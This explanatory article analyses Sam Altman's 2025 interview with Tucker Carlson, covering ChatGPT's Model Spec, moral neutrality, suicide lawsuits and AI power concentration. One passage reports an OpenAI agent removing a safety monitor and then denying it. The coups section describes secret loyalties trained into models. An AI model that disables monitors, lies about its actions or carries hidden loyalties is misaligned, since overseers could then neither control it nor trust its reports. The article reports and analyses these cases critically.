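# Sam Altman's September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson: ChatGPT's moral framework and the power of AI

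## The interview and how ChatGPT gets its rules

On 10 September 2025 the American commentator Tucker Carlson published an interview of just under an hour with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. Altman said in the interview that hundreds of millions of people talk to it every day. Carlson, a Fox News host until 2023, now runs his own programme, *The Tucker Carlson Show*. He called the episode "God, Elon Musk and the Mysterious Death of His Former Employee". He kept returning to the question of who decides what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong, which the title does not mention.

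Carlson began by asking whether AI is alive and whether it lies. He asked whether Altman had ever sensed anything divine in it, whether Altman believed in God, and whether AI would give a few people too much power. They then talked at length about ChatGPT's moral framework, who had chosen it, and where Altman had got his own morals. They used gay marriage, a lawsuit over a suicide, assisted dying and military use as test cases. When Carlson raised totalitarian control, Altman proposed legal protection for what people tell an AI. A question about copyright led to a discussion of the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of misusing other people's work. They went on to discuss Elon Musk, jobs, unforeseen dangers and Carlson's argument that AI is an unacknowledged religion, and finished with faked voices and biometric identification.

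Carlson had already interviewed Balaji's mother in January 2025. Altman thought Carlson was a friend of Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later sued it, but Carlson replied that he had no position on the dispute.

The transcripts in circulation are unofficial, and they disagree. The Singju Post (2025) printed the whole conversation; Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview* adds an introduction hostile to Altman. Both sometimes attribute words to the wrong speaker. In an exchange about whether ChatGPT might tell a suicidal person how to die, The Singju Post attributes the words "That's not crazy, that it would take" to Altman, so he seems to make a startling concession. Scraps from the Loft attributes the whole sentence to Carlson, which is the only reading that fits Altman's next line, "That's not what I'm saying". But Scraps from the Loft also attributes to Carlson the remark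 that "we" respect different societies' laws, which must be Altman's, since he was describing OpenAI's principles.

Comparing the two transcripts doesn't always show what Altman said, so anyone basing an argument on a line where they differ needs the recording. For example, in The Singju Post's transcript, Altman says that he himself probably holds moral views that the average African would find problematic, while in the Scraps from the Loft transcript he says this about Carlson.

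### From base model to assistant

Much of the dispute depends on how a chatbot gets its rules. OpenAI starts by training a base model, a program that only predicts text. During training, the program processes an enormous quantity of human writing and repeatedly estimates which fragment of text comes next. Each time, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next fragment slightly more likely. OpenAI does not specify at this stage what the model should approve of. To illustrate the point, Altman recalled a lunch-table conversation from ChatGPT's early days. One colleague compared the training to a person reading books, and another answered that they were training the model to be like "the collective of all of humanity", including both good and bad perspectives.

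A program built to produce likely text will sometimes state something false with confidence, which engineers call a hallucination. Altman gave the example of asking in what year President Tucker Carlson was born. The right reply is that Carlson was never president, but early versions of the model gave a year. In human writing, people who ask when a president was born usually mean a real president, and a date usually follows, so a date was the most likely continuation.

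Carlson had asked how that differs from lying. Altman didn't define lying but explained how the model produces an answer. A liar knows the truth and says something else to mislead, whereas on Altman's account the model was only running a calculation that favoured a number, not hiding knowledge about Carlson's career. Carlson was unpersuaded and said that even this sounded like "an act of will". Altman replied that he believes both that a big computer is multiplying huge tables of numbers and that using the result feels like more than using a fancy calculator.

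His explanation works well for the example he chose, but less well for a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the company's agents, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Giving a false account of one's own recent actions seems different from filling a gap with a plausible date. Whether the denial was a lie depends on whether the model had kept track of what it did, and the denial alone cannot settle that.

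Altman also said in September 2025 that OpenAI had mostly trained the "President Carlson" fault out and that hallucination would "get fully solved". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company was still clarifying how its models should handle false or unsupported premises almost a year later, on 18 August 2026.

The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI trains the model further on examples laid out as conversations, in which the model plays only one of the speakers. The model learns what to answer, what to refuse and what tone to use. In one common method, people compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The raters and OpenAI's engineers need to agree on what counts as a good answer, which is one reason for the Model Spec, the document Altman kept citing. According to the Wikipedia article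 *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, one of its early uses was to guide the researchers and labellers who do this work.

### The Model Spec and its chain of command

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. Other companies now publish similar documents, although *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write one. When Altman spoke to Carlson, OpenAI's Spec had three goals: to release models step by step in a way that empowers developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". In the October 2025 text, OpenAI (2025) described the last goal as protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, so the Spec openly serves OpenAI's interests as well as the public's.

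OpenAI does not want the model to pursue these goals on its own initiative. If the company trained models to obey only the instructions that seemed good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Instead, the model is supposed to follow a five-level ranking of instructions, which the Spec calls the chain of command.

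| Level | Source of the instruction | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation, not even a message from OpenAI |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages that it adds to a conversation | Root rules; OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | Businesses and programmers who build products on the models | Root and system rules |
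| User | The person typing, plus some defaults written into the Spec | Any higher level; the defaults also yield to a user's explicit request |
| Guideline | The Spec's weakest defaults | Any higher level, and even a hint from context |

To apply the ranking, the model first collects every instruction in the Spec and the conversation that might apply to a request. It discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that look like mistakes, and follows the rest. Text on a web page has no authority of its own, so the model should ignore a sentence there telling it to delete the user's files. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

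The difference between a fixed rule and a default matters most for the argument with Carlson. Neither users nor developers can switch off a fixed rule, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. A user can override a default, even implicitly. For example, the Spec contains a guideline against swearing, but it doesn't apply when a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, because the request implies that the user wants some swearing. Altman made the same distinction between "absolute bounds" and how the model should behave "if you don't say anything".

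Some of ChatGPT's defaults are easier to change than others. A hint from the user can change its tone, but OpenAI wants truthfulness and objectivity to change only when someone explicitly asks, because users would find it hard to notice an unannounced change in what the model presents as fact. Since most people never change a setting, the defaults probably shape more conversations than the prohibitions do. Altman seemed to agree, telling Carlson that he lost most sleep over very small decisions about the model's behaviour, whose effects are multiplied across hundreds of millions of people.

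### What the Spec leaves out

Altman defended the Spec mainly by saying that it lets outsiders tell a bug from an intended behaviour. This is a real but limited advantage, because the Spec covers only what OpenAI intends. It does not describe the training meant to produce the behaviour, and the public version may omit details, though OpenAI says that it is fully consistent with what the company wants from its models. It also does not cover other parts of ChatGPT, including stored memories, monitoring and separate policies on what customers may do. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version.

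The models also fall short of the Spec, as OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025, March 2026 and October 2026. In the March post, it gave several reasons. The company usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. Training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and no set of examples covers everything people will ask. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI published a set of test scenarios with the post and reported that newer models comply better than older ones, though part of the gain came from judging old models by newer rules. A reader who wants to know how ChatGPT actually responds when Carlson asks it about suicide or gay marriage therefore has to test the model, because the Spec only describes how it should respond.

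### Revisions since 2024

The Model Spec has changed often enough that any quotation from it needs a date. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) dates the first version to May 2024, and the company's release notes and later announcements give most of the other dates. The Wikipedia article also lists a version from April 2025.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First version |
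| 12 February 2025 | More stress on intellectual freedom; OpenAI gives up copyright in the text |
| 12 September 2025 | "Root" becomes the top level; new principles for agents |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a section on protecting users' ties to other people |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | False premises; the model's limits; relationships with teenagers |
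| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values |

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 12 September 2025, two days after the interview, so Altman was defending a version that the company was about to replace. The older version called its top level of authority "platform" and gave it the same authority as system messages. OpenAI renamed that level "root" and placed it above system messages, making clear which rules the company's own messages could not override. Some of the other edits drew on a public survey.

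The latest revision of the Model Spec is dated 29 October 2026; Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists no other up to 24 November. The revision groups the guidance under faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the change was made because more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions do not address. Responsibilities are divided much as before. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

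In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root rules. However, he disliked that the rule that a model should control and disclose the side effects of its actions had moved from root to user level, where a user can explicitly waive it. He also objected to OpenAI removing a section headed "Love humanity" and describing the cuts as style guidance.

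Altman told Carlson that he expected the document to get "very long and very complicated" as OpenAI adapted it to the laws and customs of different countries. The October 2026 revision only partly matches that prediction. OpenAI dropped most of the detailed rules on style, but Mowshowitz counted several new pages on how the model should use information about a person.

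## Whose moral views ChatGPT should follow

Carlson asked several times which moral framework ChatGPT follows, and Altman gave three different answers. He first described absolute limits, saying that ChatGPT should not help anyone make a biological weapon, even a biologist who only wants to learn. He then said that it should reflect a "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view" and not his own. Later, when Carlson pressed him about suicide, he said, "I don't think ChatGPT should be for or against things".

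### Averaging, neutrality and fixed limits

Suppose 60% of users condemn some practice and 40% accept it. If condemnation counts as −1 and acceptance as +1, the average is −0.2, so a chatbot that followed the average would express mild disapproval. A neutral chatbot would give the best case for each view and no verdict, and it would do the same if the split were 90 to 10. A fixed limit applies whatever the split. For example, ChatGPT should refuse to help with a bioweapon even if most users wanted it to help.

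The average also depends on how views are weighted. If the people who accept the practice use ChatGPT twice as much as the others, and OpenAI counts conversations instead of people, the average rises to about +0.14 and the chatbot mildly approves. Altman didn't say what the weights were. He talked about reflecting the user base for now and humanity eventually, but the two may have quite different averages.

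Carlson posed a good test case by asking whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are. Altman replied, "There's a version of that", then said that ChatGPT shouldn't tell users who object to gay people that they are wrong, though it might suggest another way to think about it. His answer supports tolerating users' opinions but doesn't settle what ChatGPT should say when someone asks whether gay marriage is right.

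The Model Spec's rule for moral questions is much closer to neutrality than to averaging. In the version of 11 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the model to answer questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". It made an exception for "fundamental human rights violations". If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly call them wrong. That version was in force on 10 September 2025. *SpecEval* (2025), a September paper on whether models follow such documents, gives April as the latest update, and OpenAI's next revision came two days after the interview. Altman could therefore have quoted a written rule to Carlson. OpenAI kept the rule in the October 2025 version.

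Popularity still has some influence under this rule, because the model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The exception for human rights is also a moral judgement. Someone who believes euthanasia is murder would treat it like slavery, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the model should treat the two differently. The company conceded that the rule may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong.

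Neutrality is a default that developers can override. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may never know. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI committed not to override this kind of default when adapting ChatGPT to a country, except to comply with the law. Under that commitment, OpenAI couldn't make ChatGPT adopt a country's majority view of gay marriage just because most people there held it.

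Altman's answers are compatible if he meant that OpenAI should follow people's average preference about how a chatbot behaves. Most people might prefer a neutral chatbot, whatever they think about gay marriage. But he used humanity's "moral view" and its "preferences" interchangeably, and OpenAI's evidence is about preferences.

### What OpenAI's survey measured

Two weeks before the interview, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, which the participants hadn't read. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity,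 fairness and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure compares people's choices with one model's reading of the Spec, so it is not an approval rating. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model's reading. The company also chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and did not ask them afterward whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant. It adopted some of the changes and deferred or rejected others.

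OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the chain of command. This is reasonable, since a ban on helping with bioweapons shouldn't depend on a poll of 1,000 people. But it gave the public the least influence over rules that users can't switch off, and the most over defaults they could already change themselves.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with data from the same participants, showed how much an average depends on the method. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10, and could add their own. After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of the criteria conflicted. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion ruled out unrequested religious commentary and another called for the Islamic context.

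To score each criterion, Hitzig and colleagues multiplied its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore scored twice as high as one with the same average rating from a single person. With a square root, it would have scored four times as high. They did not claim that their formula was the best. In a later test, the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

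The researchers also made a short list of up to four popular, non-conflicting criteria for each prompt, and warned that these lists often favoured the dominant views among participants. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Its short list required the answer to keep a neutral tone, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Combining people's preferences therefore produced a moral verdict on a subject very close to Carlson's test case, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against taking a stance. A different group of participants might have produced a different verdict.

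### Who decides

Altman told Carlson that OpenAI had consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" and people who had thought about the ethics of technology, then made the decisions itself. OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it writes the Spec doesn't mention moral philosophers, and its survey report refers only to "expert input". OpenAI may have consulted them privately, but without the philosophers' names or a record of what they said, outsiders can't tell whether they agreed with one another or whether OpenAI followed their advice.

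Carlson also wanted the names of the people who made the decisions. Altman declined to identify the team responsible for the model's behaviour and said Carlson should hold him accountable, because he or the board could overrule them. OpenAI's March 2026 account mentions no such veto over the group that approves the Spec. Altman may still have one, but its importance would depend on how often he uses it, which the account doesn't cover.

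It is also unclear who Altman is accountable to. Users can't vote him out, but they can stop using ChatGPT or complain. He said that users who complained had sometimes convinced OpenAI that a restriction was blocking something important. Users can also sue, as several families have done.

### Carlson's religious arguments

Carlson doubted that any such procedure could give ChatGPT's rules moral authority. His argument went roughly as follows:

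1. Until about 1945, every moral code appealed to a higher power.
2. Altman does not believe that a higher power communicates with him.
3. His moral framework must therefore come from somewhere else, namely his upbringing.
4. Because he has the final say over ChatGPT, the assumptions he grew up with will spread to billions of people.

Altman said that he was Jewish, and not only culturally, but that he did not take the Bible literally. He was "somewhat confused" about God. He believed that something bigger was going on than physics could explain, but he had not really felt any communication from it. He attributed his morals mainly to his family, community, school and religion. But he denied that he was passing them on to ChatGPT, saying that it allows plenty of things he personally disagrees with.

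Carlson's historical claim is too strong. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, published in 1789, judged actions by the pleasure and pain they cause and needed no god. Carlson could reply that he meant the codes whole societies lived by, such as Hammurabi's laws, but even if all of those appealed to a higher power, it wouldn't follow that morality needs one. In the *Euthyphro*, Plato raised a problem with basing morality on divine commands. If the gods command things because they are good, goodness doesn't depend on the command, and an unbeliever can look for it too. If things are good only because the gods command them, the gods could have made cruelty good. Many theologians answer that goodness is part of God's nature, so his commands are neither arbitrary nor subject to an outside standard. Even if they are right, OpenAI's users follow many religions, and somebody at the company would have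 to choose between them.

A version of the argument does not depend on God. People who make rules for others should be able to name an authority that those others accept. Altman names the users themselves, so it matters that they have so little say over the fixed rules.

Towards the end of the interview, Carlson argued that AI is itself a religion:

1. People assume that AI is more powerful than they are and look to it for guidance.
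2. Anything that people treat in this way is a religion.
3. Religions openly state what they stand for, in a catechism, or summary of their teaching.
4. ChatGPT stands for something too, but OpenAI does not admit what it is.
5. ChatGPT therefore guides people towards conclusions that they may not know they are reaching.

Altman had already said that he found nothing divine or spiritual about the technology. Carlson's definition of religion is the weakest step in his argument, since it would also cover a country's legal system. Narrowing it to guidance on personal decisions would still leave it too broad, because Carlson said he turns to his closest friends and his wife, as well as God, for that guidance. His demand for openness doesn't depend on the definition, because a company whose product influences so many moral decisions should publish its moral assumptions anyway.

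Altman replied, in effect, that the Model Spec is the catechism. This is a fair answer to Carlson's example. He wanted OpenAI to state whether ChatGPT was for suicide for the terminally ill, and anyone could already read in the Spec that it should take no side on whether euthanasia should be legal. Carlson could object that taking no side is also a position. OpenAI goes some way towards agreeing, as it wrote in the April 2025 text that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda". Its solution is a balanced answer, but to someone who regards assisted dying as killing, that presents killing as one reasonable option among several.

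### Assisted dying

Altman's position shifted as Carlson questioned him. He first said that "of course" ChatGPT's official position was that suicide is bad. When Carlson brought up Canada's assisted dying programme, Altman said he could imagine ChatGPT telling terminally ill people in such a country what the law allowed and why they might not want it. He said OpenAI respects different societies' laws. He thought ChatGPT might present assisted dying as an option but should not advocate it. He added that he was thinking on the spot and might change his mind.

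Carlson answered that countries which had legalised assisted dying were now killing people for destitution, inadequate housing and depression, and that it was safer to oppose all killing. Altman called this a coherent position and said he wanted more time to think about it. Carlson overstated the case of Canada, where poverty and poor housing are not legal grounds for an assisted death. Altman defended his own view with the example of a miserable 85-year-old with cancer. But Canadian patients have not needed to be close to death to qualify since 2021, so if ChatGPT follows local law, it will also present the option to some people who aren't dying. Respect for local law also can't be the whole principle, because ChatGPT should call slavery wrong even where the law allows it.

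Neutrality works better when a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal than when a user is thinking about their own death. A doctor who discusses the options has examined the patient, but ChatGPT usually has only the user's account and may not be able to distinguish a terminal illness from a treatable depression.

### Suicidal users

OpenAI does not aim for neutrality when a user is suicidal. Carlson raised a lawsuit over a suicide, apparently the one that Matthew and Maria Raine had filed on 26 August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his suicide coach and had isolated him from his loved ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its court response that November, OpenAI denied causing the death, said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than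 100 times, and pointed to the years of earlier suicidal thoughts he had described, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The number of referrals doesn't settle the dispute, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give harmful replies in between.

Altman told Carlson that suicide was perhaps the hardest of his worries. He estimated that 15,000 people a week kill themselves and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, so 1,500 of those people would be users. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said.

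The starting figure is close to the World Health Organization's estimate of more than 720,000 suicides a year, or about 14,000 a week. The multiplication is valid only if people who kill themselves use ChatGPT at the same rate as everyone else. They might use it less if many are old or live where it is unavailable, or more if people in distress seek it out. Altman also supposed that those who used ChatGPT had probably talked to it about suicide, but being a user doesn't imply that. And the calculation can't show whether ChatGPT does harm or good, because the result would be 1,500 even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

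In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate, based on actual conversations, that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was around 1.2 million people a week. This is far more than Altman's 1,500, though most of these people would not go on to die by suicide.

Altman said in September 2025 that ChatGPT repeatedly urged suicidal users to call a helpline, but that OpenAI did not alert the authorities. He thought it "very reasonable" to start doing so when a young person was seriously discussing suicide and OpenAI couldn't reach the parents, but he stressed that this was not yet company policy. He also wanted ChatGPT to refuse minors, and perhaps other fragile users, some information that adults could get by giving an innocent reason. Six days after the interview was published, he announced that OpenAI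 would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it couldn't reach them, contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. This policy protects a child only if OpenAI correctly identifies the user's age and the danger, and it gives up some of the privacy that Altman defended elsewhere in the interview.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-5 Instant model to recognise distress better and direct people to crisis services. Later that month, it added a fixed rule to its Model Spec against relationships with users that undermine their ties to other people, which is close to what the Raines alleged had happened to their son. In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for teenage users. The model should refuse to help them conceal harm, and should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there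 is a credible risk.

The courts have mostly dealt with procedure so far, and none of the rulings described here decided whether ChatGPT had caused a death. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge brought together 13 cases against OpenAI and Altman, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In a separate case over a murder-suicide, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the claims were too similar to a case in the state courts, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. By August 2026, the coordinated cases had only reached the stage of appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

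More lawsuits have followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), found that many of their allegations resembled those in the cases Meta had settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

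## Whether AI spreads power or concentrates it

Before they discussed ChatGPT's morals, Carlson suggested that AI was on course to have more power than people, which would make Altman more powerful than anyone alive. Altman took up only the question of which people would hold the power. In The Singju Post's transcript, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. He used to worry a lot that AI would concentrate power in a handful of people or companies.
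2. What happened instead is that enormous numbers of people use ChatGPT and other chatbots.
3. Those people become more capable. They get more done, start businesses and come up with new knowledge.
4. Since everyone who embraces the technology gains, power spreads.

He called this a "huge up leveling of people" and said that the trajectory could still shift. In September 2026 he returned to his earlier worry, naming concentration of power as one of the two biggest risks from AI, along with losing control of it, according to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*.

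### Using AI and controlling it

The claim that users become more capable is plausible, though some of the gains have been slow to arrive. In August 2026 Altman still predicted the greatest boom in small businesses ever seen, but he admitted that it would take longer than he had once thought (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He argues that software for a few thousand customers never used to earn back the cost of engineers, and now it can (The Next Web, *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*).

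The last step is the weak one because power is partly relative, so everyone can gain while the gaps between them widen. Suppose a company can do 100 times as much as one of its customers. If AI doubles what the customer can do and multiplies what the company can do by ten, the company can then do 500 times as much as the customer.

Using a tool also differs from controlling it. A shop that runs on ChatGPT may be better off, but OpenAI can change the model's behaviour, raise the price or close the account. The shop has no similar power over OpenAI, and it doesn't own the data centres that train and run the models. Altman recognised this problem in February 2026, when he told a summit in India that people need "agency and power" as well as tools and wealth, and warned of "extremely unbalanced compute, access". The speech, available in full in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), comes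 close to withdrawing the inference he had drawn in the Carlson interview.

Customers may not get the strongest models either. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with a system it had not released. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman said "Take our word for it" about the much more capable models to come, and outsiders had little choice but to do so.

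Open-weight models are the best evidence for Altman's view that AI spreads power. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, alter it and keep using it whatever its maker later decides. OpenAI released two in August 2025, and most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. But OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, and Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that this is awkward for a chief executive who says he fears control by a few.

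Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". Torres (2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies make such statements while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Altman could answer that hundreds of millions of people choose to use ChatGPT, but they consent only to using it, and people who never use it will also live with the consequences.

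### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Control of the strongest AI matters most if AI can replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that a would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and that a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check, and the paper describes three ways a small group might exploit that. A head of state could deploy military systems that obey nobody else. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people could keep for themselves a model far better than any other at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

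A coup carried out with AI could happen while hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, so wide use offers little protection. But the coup scenarios assume AI that is more capable, and more deeply embedded in armies, than it was when Altman spoke. A rival with comparable models might also resist. The Model Spec would not help much, because OpenAI writes its top-level rules, and an insider who planted a secret loyalty in a model would ignore the published text.

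*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without a coup. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, companies need fewer employees, and states can fund themselves by taxing automated businesses instead of wages. Citizens keep their votes, but AI may produce much of the news and culture that shapes how they vote. Replacing people with AI can be sensible in each case, and anyone who refuses may lose to competitors.

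Pensioners have plenty of political power without working, but they live among workers who expect to become pensioners, in states that need those workers. It is an open question whether rights would survive where almost nobody's labour was needed.

Carlson raised a version of this worry when he asked whether AI would displace people at the centre of the world if it came to make better decisions than they do. Altman thought it wouldn't. He said it would feel like a really smart computer whose advice people sometimes ignore, and that many users already consider ChatGPT much smarter than they are but still decide what to ask and whether to listen. He had been less relaxed at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, where he described a future in which a president could do no better than follow an AI's recommendations without understanding them. That president would still be free to ignore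 the advice, but doing so would lead to worse decisions.

### Altman's case against a single superintelligence

By October 2026 Altman had a more developed argument for spreading power. On the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, he said he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an enormous IQ. According to Parekh (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘Trillion AIs’ Future, as Anthropic Goes Public*, Altman reasoned that society is robust because many people check one another and work together, and he hoped that many AIs would do the same. He had once expected AI to tend towards one centralised mind, but teams of agents had made him more hopeful.

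Altman's argument depends on AIs having many owners, as well as on there being many AIs, because their number matters less than their independence. A trillion copies of one company's model would share the same faults, including any secret loyalty, and follow the same fixed rules. They could check one another's arithmetic, but they would be poor protection against the company that made them.

In a speech in India, he also accepted that sharing control means some things will go wrong, in exchange for avoiding one thing going "mega wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian rule. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, agrees that concentrated power is the greatest risk, and adds that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. The trade-off is attractive if the failures stay small, but one of them could be an engineered pandemic. In the same speech, Altman gave the example of openly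 available biology models that could help people create new pathogens.

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman told his own staff that month about three proposals for developing AI safely. The first was an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second, which he named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, was to merge the leading laboratories. In the third, named after the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company would get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman favoured the inspectorate and rejected the single dominant company, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). But he also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to agree. Its rivals could all reason the same way, in which case none of the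 companies would slow down.

### Influence as a form of power

A company can have power over people without giving them orders, and Altman seemed to take this kind of power more seriously in the interview. He had already expressed the worry about very small decisions that kept him awake. In June 2025 he wrote that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" could do a great deal of harm, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. In October 2025 he was still more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

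Scale matters here because the errors don't cancel out. A million people who ask a million friends for advice get pushed in different directions, but if they all ask the same model, even a slight bias in it pushes them all the same way.

Altman gave the example of em dashes. He had noticed real people picking up ChatGPT's rhythm and diction, including its frequent use of em dashes, an effect nobody at OpenAI had intended. This is only an anecdote, but there is better evidence that something like this happens. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) analysed about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release.

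Changing someone's opinions is harder than changing their vocabulary. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

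This is fairly reassuring about hidden bias, at least on one policy over two months. But Altman was worried about the total effect, which could still be large. If 1 point meant that one person in a hundred changed sides, and all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had discussed the policy with it, 8 million people would have changed their minds, more than enough to decide a close election. Judging by the larger figure, a company that wanted to persuade people would do better to have its chatbot argue openly, although users would then notice and could complain or leave.

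### AI privilege and surveillance

When Carlson asked whether AI would become a means of totalitarian control, Altman said the policy he would most like to see passed was an AI privilege. It would protect what people tell a chatbot about their health or legal problems from the government, just as existing privilege protects what they tell a doctor or lawyer. He confirmed that the authorities could at the time demand such conversations from OpenAI.

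Altman's comparison works better for lawyers than for doctors. Since *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), American federal courts have recognised a privilege for psychotherapists but no general one for doctors, and hospitals can release records under a court order. Altman also agreed with Carlson that OpenAI gave users' information to others only under subpoena, though he promised to double-check. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it might refer users to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

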